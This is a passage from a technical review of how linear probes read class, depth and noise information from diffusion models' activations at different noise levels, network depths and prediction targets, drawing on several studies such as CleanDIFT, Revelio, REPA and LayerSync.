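The d columns of U_k are the directions belonging to class k, and V_k contains the directions of all the other classes. The entries of a and e are independent and standard normal. An image therefore varies with standard deviation 1 along its own class's directions and with a smaller standard deviation, delta, along those of the other classes. The smaller variation represents detail irrelevant to the class, such as the background.

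Suppose first that the class is known. The posterior mean then shrinks each part of the noisy image separately:

class content kept = 1 / (1 + sigma²)

detail kept = delta² / (delta² + sigma²)

Both factors have the form S / (S + sigma²), which applies to a single spatial frequency, with S = 1 for class content and S = delta² for detail. Since delta is below 1, the detail shrinks faster. For delta = 0.3, the class factor is 1.8 times the detail factor at sigma = 0.3, 6.1 times at sigma = 1 and 10.1 times at sigma = 3. If this were the only effect of noise, more noise would always give cleaner features.

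But the class is not known. The ideal denoiser weights the K possible answers by their probabilities w_1, …, w_K given the noisy image, so it multiplies the part of the image along class l's directions by

w_l / (1 + sigma²) + (1 − w_l) delta² / (delta² + sigma²)

When one probability is close to 1, the correct class's directions get the large factor and all others get the small one. Under heavy noise the probabilities approach 1/K, so every direction gets the same factor.

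To combine the two effects, Li and colleagues divide the energy (sum of squares) of the denoiser's output along the correct class's directions by its energy along all the others. The table shows their approximation of this ratio for delta = 0.3, ten classes and five directions per class, the defaults in their simulations.

| Sigma | Class content kept | Detail kept | First factor ÷ second | Probability of the correct class | Energy ratio |
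|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.00 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 3.0 | 0.94 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 6.1 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Up to about sigma = 0.5, the noise barely reduces certainty about the class while the denoiser removes most of the detail, so the energy ratio more than doubles. By sigma = 1, the probability of the correct class has dropped to 0.22, and the ratio falls sharply with it. The denoiser could still separate class content from detail very well at that noise level, but only if it were given the class.

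The derivation assumes that the classes' directions are perpendicular, that each class has the same number of them, and that all classes are equally common. None of these assumptions seems to matter much. In simulations with two classes, the ratio still had a peak when the directions met at 30 degrees, when one class had ten directions and the other two, and when one class made up 80% of the data.

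A fourth, more important assumption is that every class has the same mean, zero, so the classes differ only in the directions along which they vary. When Li and colleagues simulated well-separated clusters instead, the peak vanished. Accuracy was 100% up to sigma = 0.098 and then fell steadily, to 52.6% at 1.492. The two-class example with points at +mu and −mu behaves the same way. A peak therefore requires classes that overlap somewhat before noise is added.

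The theorem also concerns an energy ratio, whereas the experiments measure the accuracy of a linear probe. In the theorem's data model, an image and its negative belong to the same class, which suits a classifier that compares energies better than one that compares weighted sums. Li and colleagues tried such a classifier on real activations, assigning each CIFAR-10 image to the class whose main directions captured most of its energy. It was less accurate than the linear probe, but its accuracy peaked more sharply, rising from 87.0% at sigma = 0.008 to 90.9% at 0.06 and falling to 53.8% at 1.923. This supports the proposed mechanism, though the link to linear probes remains empirical.

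The theory doesn't explain why the features are so good with almost no noise. Removing a trace of noise is nearly the same as copying the input, which a network can do without representing any classes. Li and colleagues trained separate networks for single noise levels, and the one for sigma = 0.002 reached only 32.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training on three noise levels at once raised this to 58.6%. A diffusion model uses the same weights at every timestep, so what it learns from harder denoising tasks also shapes its activations on nearly clean photographs.

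### Models that memorise lose the peak

The explanation assumes that the network has learned the distribution of the data. A network with enough capacity and too few training images can instead store the images. Li and colleagues trained U-Nets on subsets of CIFAR-10 ranging from 256 to 32,768 images. With the larger subsets, probe accuracy rose and then fell as noise increased, as usual. With the smaller ones, the peak flattened and eventually disappeared, so that accuracy only fell.

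The same change occurred during a single training run on 4,096 images. Up to about 7.5 million iterations, the accuracy curve had a peak and the model generated new pictures. Later, the model's outputs increasingly copied training images, the curve declined steadily with noise, and the highest accuracy across noise levels dropped. Runs on small sets of pet photographs and Tiny-ImageNet images showed the same pattern.

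Li and colleagues call the peak a reliable sign that a model generalises. Their simulation with well-separated clusters limits that claim, because the peak was missing there for a reason unrelated to memorisation. The peak is more useful for tracking one model on one dataset, where the classes stay the same and only the training changes.

The plankton study supports the same conclusion, although it compares accuracy and not the shape of the curve. Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues probed two versions of their model, one saved when its error on validation images was lowest and a later one that had overfitted. Accuracy dropped from 92.4% to 88.1% in the later version. The overfitted version still scored better on a standard measure of how realistic its generated images are, so more realistic images do not guarantee better features.

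### The best timestep depends on the task

In the theory, "detail" means whatever is irrelevant to the label. A texture that is useless for estimating depth may distinguish two species, so the best noise level should depend on the task. *CleanDIFT* (Stracke, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) tested linear probes on activations from the same place in the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Segmentation of everyday photographs worked best near t = 100, while depth estimation in indoor scenes worked best near t = 300.

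A third task was to match corresponding points between two pictures, such as the same ear on two cats. It used the similarity between activations, without a trained probe. Tang and colleagues (2023) had found that t = 261 worked best for this task, and Stracke and colleagues adopted that value.

The table converts the timesteps to sigma, using each model's own noise schedule.

| Task | Model | Best timestep | Sigma | Source |
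|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton type | U-Net on pixels | 25 (cosine schedule) | 0.05 | Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues |
| Object class, CIFAR-10 | U-Net on pixels | – | 0.06 | Li and colleagues |
| Object class, miniImageNet | Transformer on latents | – | 0.2 | Li and colleagues |
| Segmentation | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 100 | 0.34 | Stracke and colleagues |
| Matching points | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 261 | 0.72 | Stracke and colleagues |
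| Depth | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 299 | 0.83 | Stracke and colleagues |

The three Stable Diffusion results are the easiest to compare, and their order has a plausible explanation. Segmentation depends on the boundaries between objects, which noise blurs. The depth of a room changes gradually over large areas, so it survives more noise, and noise can even help by removing surface patterns that could mislead the probe. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it used different photographs for the two tasks.

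Plankton classes may differ only by a small spine or faint internal banding, which is consistent with a peak at very low noise. CIFAR-10 peaks at almost the same sigma, even though telling a ship from a horse does not depend on such details. Image size may explain the low CIFAR-10 peak. A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 by 32 pixels, so even a large object covers few of them, and the same sigma hides more of it. The noise level at a peak therefore can't measure how coarse a property is unless the model and image size are the same.

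The probe curve depends on how the model was trained as well as on the pictures. Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues compared two models with the same data and task that differed only in how much weight the training loss gave to each timestep. With equal weights, probe accuracy declined steadily as noise increased. With less weight on nearly clean images, accuracy fell much less.

Different timesteps also provide partly different information. Li and colleagues trained probes at the best timestep and the two timesteps on each side of it, then averaged the five outputs. This raised accuracy from 67.2% to 72.0% for one ImageNet U-Net. For the diffusion transformer, the gain was under one percentage point with correct training labels. When 80% of the training labels were wrong, accuracy rose nine points, from 47.3% to 56.3%.

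### How much of the fall comes from the noise itself?

Raising t adds noise to the input and also changes the timestep given to the network, which alters how it processes the image. Li and colleagues separated these effects by giving the network a clean photograph with a nonzero t. As t increased, probe accuracy on CIFAR and on a set of flower photographs still rose and then fell, and the network's estimates of the clean image lost fine detail. They concluded that added noise speeds up the decline but isn't its root cause.

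The ideal denoiser also behaves this way, because its class probabilities depend on t as well as on the image, and so flatten at high t even when the image is clean. In the worked example with delta = 0.3, the energy ratio peaks at just over 10 near sigma = 0.55 for clean inputs, compared with 3.3 near sigma = 0.5 for noisy ones. On this theory, clean inputs should give better features at every timestep.

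Stable Diffusion did not follow that prediction. When Stracke and colleagues ran the same control on the point-matching task, performance peaked lower and declined faster with clean inputs than with noisy ones. They attribute this to a mismatch with training, which never pairs a clean image with a high timestep. The control shows that the timestep input alone can change how useful the activations are, but because removing the noise introduces this mismatch, it can't measure how much of the decline the noise causes.

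CleanDIFT avoids the mismatch through additional training. A frozen copy of Stable Diffusion receives noised photographs with the matching timesteps, while a second copy receives the clean photographs and no timestep. Small extra networks, called projection heads, take the second copy's activations and a timestep t, and predict the frozen copy's activations at that t. The heads and the second copy are trained together to maximise the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual activations at 11 places in the network. The random noise is independent of the clean photograph, so the second copy cannot predict it and learns only what the photograph determines. Training takes 400 steps, about half an hour on one GPU. Afterwards, a probe can usually read the second copy's activations directly, without the heads.

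These noise-free features beat even standard features taken at their best timestep. Depth error (RMSE) fell from 0.469 to 0.444, and segmentation improved. In point matching, the share of points placed correctly rose from 66.5% to 68.3%. Whole-image classification improved only slightly, as Stracke and colleagues had expected, because averaging over positions already cancels much of the noise.

Part of the problem is that the noise itself affects the activations. Stracke and colleagues ran the network on the noise alone and scaled the resulting activations to fit those of the noised photograph. Even at t = 261, the scaled activations accounted for a substantial part of the variance. If this were the only problem, averaging the activations over several noise samples should solve it. The 66.5% baseline in point matching already averaged eight samples, and the noise-free features still beat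 it by 1.8 points. Without averaging, their advantage was 2.8 points, so averaging closed only about a third of the gap. The rest may come from detail that the noise obscures in every sample, or from the second copy combining information from all timesteps.

The depth experiment comes closest to separating the effect of noise from that of timestep. Stracke and colleagues kept the projection heads, which let them produce noise-free activations for any t and train a probe on each. The best timestep moved from 299 with noisy inputs to 499 without noise. Accuracy still declined at higher t, but much less than with noisy inputs. For this task, input noise seems to cause most of the decline and timestep-dependent processing the rest. This split is approximate because the heads have shortcut connections, which can pass on detail from the clean photograph that the original network would not have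 at that timestep.

### Comparing the network with its own input

A probe on a denoiser's activations might succeed only because the information was already easy to decode from the noisy photograph. Franzese, Martini and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Abstractions in Generative Diffusion Models*, checked this by training linear probes on both the noisy images and the denoiser's activations. They used Shapes3D, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of one object in a simple room. The generating program supplies exact labels for the object's shape, size and colour, the wall and floor colours, and the orientation.

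Linear probes on the network's activations were more accurate throughout than probes on the noisy images. At high noise, a probe could still identify the labels from the activations but not from the noisy image. The network can't have added information about the scene, so it must have rearranged what was left into a form that a linear probe can use more easily. The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction, because the probes had only 246 training images, each with 12,288 pixel values, and a linear classifier on raw pixels might do better with more examples.

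Franzese and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the noisy image and each label, which measures how much information the image contains about the label, whether or not a linear probe can extract it. Like the entropy estimate of Handke and colleagues, their estimate compares the model's predictions with and without the label. It sums the weighted squared differences from the highest noise level down to the level of interest. Wall colour, floor colour and shape emerged at higher noise than the other attributes, as they did with the probes. Franzese and colleagues relate this order to how much of the picture each attribute affects.

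Neither measurement follows an image during generation, so neither shows when a generated picture's content is settled. To find out, Franzese and colleagues stopped stochastic runs partway and finished each one 100 times with fresh noise, much as Ho and colleagues had done with faces. In one example, they stopped a run while the picture was still quite noisy. The continuations they display matched in shape and all three colours but differed in size and orientation.

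On Shapes3D, the continuations began to agree at about the noise level where the probes became accurate. This is expected for a well-trained model with a stochastic sampler and no prompt, because its partly denoised images resemble noised photographs. The match between the two noise levels may not hold for DDIM or for runs with a text prompt.

Even for a stochastic sampler without a prompt, content is settled long before the noise falls to the level at which a probe is most accurate. In the re-noising experiments of Sclocchi and colleagues, ImageNet pictures changed class at around t = 500, where sigma is about 3.4. At that noise level, Li and colleagues' probe on the diffusion transformer was right for 16% of miniImageNet images, well above the 1% expected by chance but far below its best. The probe was most accurate at sigma = 0.2, or about t = 60 on the same schedule, which a model would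 reach much later in generation.

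## Probes at different depths of the network

An image's category is usually easiest to decode from layers around or past the middle of a denoising network, and harder to decode near the output. Xiang and colleagues varied both depth and noise in their grid of probes, but later studies compare more architectures and properties. These studies also test a common explanation for the drop near the output, which is that the last blocks convert the network's representation of the image back into pixels or noise.

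### Breeds and object categories in a U-Net

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) compared the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net and the first three stages of its decoder, the second half of the network. They added noise to real photographs for a chosen t and ran the network with an empty prompt, so that any information about the category had to come from the picture. Most of their comparisons use t = 25, which adds very little noise (sigma is about 0.15).

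A separate classifier was trained on the activations from each place. Each classifier has four convolutional layers and about 40 million parameters, and takes the whole grid of positions as input. Unlike a linear probe, it can compute part of the answer itself. A sparse autoencoder was also trained on the activations averaged over positions, with 32 features active per image.

On Oxford-IIIT Pet, a dataset of photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, the classifier named the breed correctly for 88.61% of test images using features from the second decoder stage, but for only 69.97% using features from the bottleneck. The second stage was also best for telling aircraft models apart, and accuracy fell sharply at the third. On Caltech-101, which has about a hundred varied categories such as elephants and sailing ships, the second stage was again the most accurate, but the bottleneck was much closer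 to it.

The sparse features may explain this result. On the pet photographs, bottleneck features tended to group pictures of animals in similar positions, regardless of breed. Features from the second stage grouped pictures of one breed, and features from the third grouped textures such as grass. On Caltech-101, however, bottleneck features grouped pictures by category, while some second-stage features responded to sketches or to any object on a white background.

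Kim and colleagues hypothesize that the bottleneck holds coarse shape. Coarse shape is enough to separate an elephant from a ship, but two breeds of terrier have nearly the same outline. The results fit this hypothesis, although resolution could also contribute. The bottleneck has the coarsest grid in the network, and a convolutional classifier can use the finer grid of a later stage to detect details such as ears and fur. Resolution could also affect the results of Tinaz and colleagues, who compare blocks of the same model on layout.

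### A purity score with an odd scale

To put a number on how specific the sparse features are, Kim and colleagues took the ten images that activate a feature most and computed the standard deviation of their class labels. They averaged this over the 1000 most active features. A low value is meant to show that each feature's images share a class. These are the values at t = 25:

| Place in the U-Net | Pet breeds | Caltech-101 | ImageNet |
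|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.48 | 9.35 | 25.35 |
| Decoder stage 1 | 9.90 | 15.65 | 29.10 |
| Decoder stage 2 | 8.59 | 21.33 | 34.3 |
| Decoder stage 3 | 9.67 | 25.61 | 36.38 |

This score is misleading because class labels are arbitrary numbers. A feature that responds only to breeds 4 and 5, equally often, scores 0.5, while an equally specific feature that responds only to breeds 1 and 37 scores 18. Ten pictures drawn at random from 37 equally common breeds would score roughly 10, so every value in the pet column is close to chance. The accuracy gap of almost 19 points is much better evidence that breeds are best decoded from the second stage.

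The Caltech-101 differences are too large to dismiss in this way. Random pictures from a hundred equally common categories would score around 28, which is only a rough guide because Caltech-101's categories are not equally common. The bottleneck scores far below that, at 9.35, while the third decoder stage is only slightly below it, at 25.61. The layers rank in the same order on ImageNet, but ImageNet's numbering puts many related classes next to each other, so a feature that responds to all kinds of dogs can score well.

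On Caltech-101, the bottleneck has the purest features, while the second decoder stage gives the best classifier accuracy. These results are compatible because purity depends on whether single directions line up with categories, whereas a classifier can combine hundreds of directions that each carry little meaning alone.

Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the top images of 100 features from each place. It rated 47% of the second-stage features and 25% of the bottleneck features as fine-grained. They warn that its judgments are noisy and sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

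### Noise changes the level more than the order

The best noise level also depended on the task. In the second decoder stage, pet breeds were purest at t = 25, with a purity score of 8.59 (lower is purer), compared with 8.99 at t = 0, 8.94 at t = 200 and 9.53 at t = 500. In the bottleneck, the broad categories of Caltech-101 were purest at t = 200, where sigma is about 0.56. Their score was 8.17 there, compared with 11.91 at t = 0, 9.35 at t = 25 and 16.65 at t = 500.

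Those two series differ in both layer and dataset, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the task from that of depth. The classifier results all come from the second decoder stage, and they show the same pattern: low t was best for breeds and aircraft, and an intermediate t was best for Caltech-101. Fine distinctions therefore tolerate less noise even when the layer stays the same.

Kim and colleagues probed four models for pet breeds, varying network depth and noise level together. The models included DeepFloyd-IF, a U-Net that works on pixels, and DiT, the diffusion transformer of Peebles and Xie.

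| Model | Place | Accuracy at t = 25 | Accuracy at t = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Bottleneck | 69.97% | 68.03% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Decoder stage 2 | 88.61% | 86.89% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Bottleneck | 56.80% | 56.15% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Decoder stage 2 | 84.74% | 81.77% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | Bottleneck | 61.16% | 54.08% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | Decoder stage 2 | 84.08% | 76.09% |
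| DiT | Block 10 | 87.49% | 80.89% |
| DiT | Block 14 | 88.61% | 83.02% |

In every model, the depth with higher accuracy at t = 25 also had higher accuracy at t = 200. The extra noise lowered accuracy by similar amounts at both depths, so the layer and timestep can be chosen more or less independently within this range. But both timesteps have much less noise than the stage of generation when the image's layout is settled, and the better depth could be different there.

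A layer's position in the network doesn't determine how decodable its contents are. Probe accuracy at the bottleneck differs by 13 points between the two versions of Stable Diffusion at t = 25, even though the models differ mainly in their text encoder and training data. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy dips at the first decoder stage before rising at the second, while in DeepFloyd-IF it already rises at the first.

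### Diffusion transformers also peak before the end

A diffusion transformer has the same resolution at every depth, so resolution can't explain a peak at a particular block. Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on blocks 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22 of the 28-block DiT. Block 14 had the purest features for pet breeds, scoring 9.05 against 10.18 at block 6 and 9.84 at block 22 (lower is purer). The scale is as insensitive here as it was for the U-Net. Block 14 also had higher classifier accuracy than block 10, but only by about one point at t = 25.

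Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) obtained a clearer profile in *Representation Alignment for Generation* by training linear probes for ImageNet categories on the averaged activations of each block in SiT-XL/2. This model has DiT's architecture but learns to predict velocity, the difference between the image and the noise. Probe accuracy climbed to a peak at layer 20 of 28 and then dropped quickly, and DiT behaved similarly. The peak at layer 20 need not conflict with Kim and colleagues' result of block 14, since the two studies used different models, categories and classifiers, and Kim and colleagues sampled only every fourth block.

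Yu and colleagues suggest that after layer 20 the network has to move away from semantic content to produce the image's high-frequency detail. Haghighi, van Delft and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *LayerSync*. They measured the correlations between the blocks of a fully trained SiT-XL/2 and found three groups. They describe the early blocks as handling local features, the middle blocks as handling global features, and the last blocks as a decoder that returns to the format of the latent.

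The correlations show that there are groups, but not what each group does. The label "decoder" is based on probe results like those of Yu and colleagues and on the last blocks' position just before the output. A drop in linear probe accuracy doesn't prove that the network has discarded the category, because later blocks may rearrange it into a form that a linear probe on averaged activations can't use.

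Finding spatial information in a layer depends heavily on how its activations are read, because the information can be present without lying along the three directions of greatest variation. Kim and colleagues coloured each position in the activations of Stable Diffusion and DiT by its values along those three directions. The colours separated objects and their parts in Stable Diffusion but blended together at every depth in DiT, so Kim and colleagues concluded that DiT has less spatially localised information. However, Haghighi and colleagues were able to segment photographs with linear probes trained on SiT's blocks, and the probes improved with depth until shortly before the end of the network.

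### Training can move the peak

If the depth profile were a necessary result of denoising, a change to the training loss should leave it roughly where it was. Yu and colleagues tried such a change, called REPA. During training they also show the clean image to DINOv2, an image encoder that learned without labels and whose features separate categories well. A small extra network translates the diffusion transformer's activations at one block, usually block 8, into DINOv2's feature space, and the loss becomes

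loss = velocity error − lambda × average similarity to the DINOv2 features

where the average runs over image patches and lambda sets the strength. The diffusion transformer sees only the noisy image, so it must learn to predict features of the clean one.

Probe accuracy rose, and the activations closely resembled DINOv2's after only eight blocks. Higher accuracy at block 8 is expected because the extra loss directly rewards it, so the effect on image quality is more informative. REPA reached the quality of an ordinary SiT-XL with more than 17.5 times fewer training steps. Yu and colleagues attribute this to early alignment leaving the remaining blocks free to capture detail.

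If that explanation is right, alignment should help less when applied later in the network. In *DiverseDiT++*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested alignment at several positions in a 12-block SiT. They measured Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. Without alignment, the FID was 12.04. Aligning block 5 reduced it to 5.37, block 8 to 7.67 and block 10 to 10.85. With a different encoder, the gains were smaller and also shrank with depth, disappearing by block 10.

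Aligning blocks 2, 5 and 8 together gave 13.25, slightly worse than no alignment at all. Li, Yang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of diversity between blocks. They found that aligning a single block made it less similar to the others, and that image quality across many models was better when blocks differed more. This explanation and that of Yu and colleagues both require the blocks to do different jobs. The pattern of similarity between blocks also stayed much the same across denoising timesteps, so the division into groups doesn't seem to depend on the noise level. (Similarity between blocks doesn't reveal what a probe could read from them, though.)

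LayerSync needs no outside encoder because Haghighi and colleagues train an early block to resemble a deeper block of the same network, and stop the training signal from flowing back into the deeper one. They never use the last 20% of blocks as targets, because they regard those as specialised for low-level decoding. To examine the effect on probes, they aligned block 8 with block 16, trained for 160 epochs, and compared the result with an ordinary SiT trained for 1400 epochs. Both had an FID of about 8.3, so image quality could not explain any difference between the probes.

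Self-alignment raised classification accuracy by 32.4% and segmentation scores by 63.3% relative to the ordinary model, averaged over the blocks. The depth profile became flatter, its peak rose, and the best block often shifted to the one used as the alignment target. Two networks that generate equally good images can therefore have quite different depth profiles, so the layer 20 result should not be assumed to hold for other trained models.

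Choosing pairs of blocks according to the three groups improved results only modestly over choosing them at random. Random pairs lowered the FID of SiT-XL from 17.98 to 12.24 on average, while pairs chosen by group lowered it to 11.24.

### What the network has to output

For an ideal network, predicting velocity is equivalent to predicting the clean image or the noise. But if the last blocks convert content into the output format, the choice of target should affect a real network's internal representations. Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026) tested this with matched 12-block transformers in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*.

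Their noisy image is x_t = (1 − a) x_0 + a eps, where a is the share of noise. The velocity v = x_0 − eps can then be rewritten as

v = (x_0 − x_t) / a

and the best guess of it is (xhat_0 − x_t) / a. A network that outputs velocity must therefore reproduce the noisy input x_t, noise included, as part of its answer. A network that outputs the clean image only needs xhat_0, since the sampler can subtract x_t afterwards.

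This matters because of how a transformer passes information forward. Each block adds its result to a running vector for every token, known as the residual stream:

h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l, t)

If the output depends on the noise, the residual stream must carry the noise through every block, and each block must compute on a noisy input. Liang and colleagues call this requirement residual-stream burden. The burden is heavy for large patches of pixels. A 16 by 16 colour patch has 768 values, but eight directions account for 90% of the variance in clean photographs, whereas the velocity requires 668.

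Linear probes were trained to predict ImageNet categories after each of the first 11 blocks. The transformer was not given the class label, so the category had to come from the image. The table gives accuracy just before the final block. Two of the models work on DINOv2 features instead of pixels, and a decoder turns their output into an image.

| Works on | Predicts | 25% noise | 50% noise | 75% noise |
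|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Clean image | 25.32% | 27.54% | 22.82% |
| Pixels | Velocity | 5.38% | 4.56% | 3.47% |
| Pixels, wider stream | Velocity | 25.51% | 27.81% | 22.88% |
| DINOv2 features | Clean features | 80.15% | 80.09% | 80.06% |
| DINOv2 features | Velocity | 81.09% | 81.07% | 80.93% |
| DINOv2 features, before the transformer | – | 79.87% | 80.49% | 80.82% |

At 50% noise, linear probes on two velocity predictors score 81.07% and 4.56%. Most of that gap comes from the input space rather than from what the transformer blocks learned. The higher-scoring model takes noisy DINOv2 features as input, and a linear probe on those features scores 80.49% before they enter the transformer. The noise has little effect on this result because the probe averages over 256 positions, which reduces independent noise by a factor of 16.

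The comparison within pixel space isolates the effect of the prediction target. In the last blocks, the clean-image predictor reached 27.54% and the velocity predictor 4.56%. The gap was already present well before those blocks, and at the best depth the figures were 35.05% and 6.80%. Categories never become comparably decodable at any depth in a velocity predictor of this kind, so a loss of information in the last blocks doesn't explain the gap.

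The clean-image predictor also loses accuracy before the end, from 35.05% to 27.54%. It doesn't output noise, so converting content back into noise can't explain the loss, but converting content into pixels could. The DINOv2 models are consistent with this explanation. They output features from which categories are easy to read, and at each noise level their accuracy just before the final block was at most 0.8 points lower than at the input.

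### Is the target itself responsible?

A clean-image predictor might simply be a better model, with better features for an unrelated reason. The velocity predictor in pixel space failed as a generator, with an FID of 139.83 compared with 10.19 for the clean-image predictor. Liang and colleagues therefore changed the burden while keeping the prediction target fixed.

One control experiment kept the clean image as the target but rescaled its patches so that all 768 directions had equal variance. The rescaling is reversible, so it loses no information, but the FID rose to 132.95 and categories became hard to decode at every depth. A clean target therefore helps only when its variance is concentrated in a few directions.

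Other controls kept velocity as the target but changed the architecture to make predicting it less demanding. Three existing designs, DeCo, PixelDiT and DiP, send the noisy pixels to the output by a separate route, so the main blocks don't have to carry them. Categories were much easier to decode from those blocks than from the plain velocity predictor. Liang and colleagues' own design widens the residual stream by giving each patch 16 running vectors, one for each 4 by 4 part of it, while the blocks keep their original width. With almost the same computation, it reached 27.81%, level with the clean-image predictor, and its best depth reached 36.18%.

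These pixel models all learn from the same noisy images, yet their depth profiles differ, and two velocity predictors can differ as much as a velocity predictor and a clean-image predictor. The profile therefore depends on more than diffusion training and the prediction target. It also depends on how much information the main blocks must pass to the output and on their capacity to carry it.

The noise level had a smaller effect than either of these. As noise increased from 25% to 75%, the clean-image predictor's accuracy rose by about two points and then fell by almost five, showing the familiar peak at an intermediate noise level. The plain velocity predictor's accuracy only fell, and it was far lower than the clean-image predictor's at each noise level.

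### Looking for the noise at each depth

*The Noise-Transmission Burden of Diffusion Network* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem by probing for the noise instead of the semantic content. If late blocks turn semantic content back into noise, the noise should be hard to decode in the middle of a noise-predicting network and easier near its end.

The network is JiT, a 12-block transformer that operates on pixels. Each patch of 768 values passes through a layer of 128 before the first block, which discards at least 640 directions of the noisy patch. The noise in those directions is independent of everything the network receives, so the best guess for it is zero, and no later computation can recover it. At most 128/768, or one sixth, of the noise variance can therefore be decoded anywhere in the network.

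Kang and colleagues prove that this loss sets a minimum error for the estimated clean image. The estimate is the noisy image minus sigma times the predicted noise, so any noise missing from the prediction stays in the estimate, multiplied by sigma. If r of d directions pass through the input, the total squared error is at least sigma² (d − r), here an average of 5 sigma² / 6 per pixel value. At sigma = 19, the predicted minimum is 300.833, and the trained network's error was 300.836. A clean-image predictor with the same bottleneck at its input had an error of 0.110.

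They then fitted a linear probe for the noise at the entrance and after every block, at six noise levels. These are shares of the noise variance that the probe recovered, for a selection of depths:

| Noise sigma | Entrance | After block 6 | After block 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1666 | 0.1666 | 0.1665 |
| 1 | 0.1661 | 0.1661 | 0.1660 |
| 0.25 | 0.1587 | 0.1587 | 0.1587 |
| 0.11 | 0.1340 | 0.1339 | 0.1351 |
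| 0.05 | 0.0830 | 0.0825 | 0.0833 |

How well a linear probe recovers the noise depends on the noise level and hardly on depth. When sigma is high, the input is nearly all noise, and the probe recovers almost all of it. When sigma is low, the image dominates, and the probe has trouble separating the faint noise from it. At every noise level, the network carries the noise all the way through, without losing it in the middle blocks and regaining it later.

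Liang and colleagues showed each network the same picture with 128 different samples of noise and measured how much its activations varied. In their velocity predictor, this variation shrank through much of the network and then grew. At 50% noise, it rose from 0.039 at block 10 to 0.085 at block 12, while in the clean-image predictor it fell from 0.043 to 0.015.

The two results can both be true, because a linear probe can rescale a faint signal. A network could carry the noise weakly through its middle blocks, where a linear probe could still decode it, and amplify it near the output. The usual interpretation would then be partly right, since late blocks would prepare the noise for output but wouldn't have to recreate it. But the experiments use different targets and entry points, and nobody has yet made both measurements on the same network.

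As a control, Kang and colleagues kept the narrow entrance and the noise target but added a suitably scaled copy of the noisy input to the output, so the blocks only had to supply a scaled clean image. The FID fell from 412.11 to 9.15, almost the same as the 9.13 achieved by predicting the clean image directly. When the network learned the scaling itself, the learned value was close to the ideal at moderate and high noise. Liang and colleagues obtained a similar result by adding a learned shortcut, initialized at zero, to their velocity predictor, which lowered the FID to 9.99.

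Kang and colleagues also removed the narrow entrance and varied the width of the residual stream. At a width of 768, the noisy patch alone can fill the stream. Widening the noise predictor's stream to 896 raised the share of the noisy patch that a linear probe could recover at the end of the network from 78% to 94%, and lowered the FID from 404 to 93. A clean-image predictor does not need to carry the whole noisy patch. With a width of 128, too narrow to hold the patch, it estimated the clean image more accurately at sigma = 1 than the noise predictor of width 768.

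The extra capacity a noise predictor needs depends on the noise level. Kang and colleagues used a pretrained U-Net as a stand-in for the ideal denoiser and measured the part of its output that a linear formula could not reproduce. Six directions accounted for 95% of that part's variance at sigma = 9, compared with 416 at sigma = 0.11. The nonlinear part is smaller at low noise but spread over many more directions, as one would expect of fine detail.

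SiT works on compressed latents in 2-by-2 patches, so each token carries only 16 values of noisy input in a 1152-dimensional stream. This leaves plenty of capacity for both noise and content, which may be why categories are decodable in SiT even though it predicts velocity. Limited capacity is therefore unlikely to explain why accuracy drops after its peak at layer 20. Producing a detailed latent is a more likely cause, especially since accuracy also drops in a model that predicts clean images.

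## Probes on images while they are being generated

When a network receives a noised photograph, the original image already exists. In a recorded generation run, the label comes from the finished image, so a probe at an early step predicts the result of all the later steps. Its accuracy depends on both the network and how the sampler turns noise into images.

### Finding an object before it is visible

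Chen and colleagues began this line of work in 2023. They generated 1000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 15 steps, each from its own prompt and starting noise. They then discarded explicit pictures, visibly corrupted ones (about 10%), pictures without depth, such as black-and-white comic art, and pictures in which the labelling model found no prominent object. They trained the probes on 246 of the remaining 617 pictures and tested them on the other 371, so the results cover only runs that went well.

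With 16 self-attention layers and 15 steps, they needed 240 linear probes for the object's outline and another 240 for depth.

Accuracy rose steeply over the first five steps and then levelled off. In some examples, a probe outlined the object as early as step 2. The table gives the scores at steps 5 and 15, along with two controls.

| What the probe reads | Outline (Dice), step 5 | Outline (Dice), step 15 | Depth (RMSE), step 5 | Depth (RMSE), step 15 |
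|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Image autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Denoising network with random weights | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The autoencoder control tests whether the partly denoised latent already shows the object. It applies the probe to a self-attention layer of the autoencoder that converts latents into images. At step 5, the probe detected almost nothing.

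This control probably exaggerates the gap. The autoencoder was trained only on clean latents and, unlike the denoising network, doesn't receive the timestep or the prompt. Chen and colleagues also ran their labelling models on the image decoded at each step. The outlining model failed on the early images, and for one hotel room the depth model failed until step 11. But those images were decoded from the noisy latent. The network's estimate of the clean image, xhat_0, contains much less noise, so an object could be visible there while the noisy latent still looks like static.

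Depth was also easier to decode from the second half of the U-Net (the decoder) than from the first (the encoder). At step 15, the error was 0.47 to 0.52 in three decoder layers and 0.52 to 0.56 in two encoder layers. All five layers have a 16 by 16 grid, so resolution can't explain the difference. Convolutional layers generally gave weaker results than self-attention layers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to depth requiring a view of the whole image.

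### Comparing probes with the network's own guess

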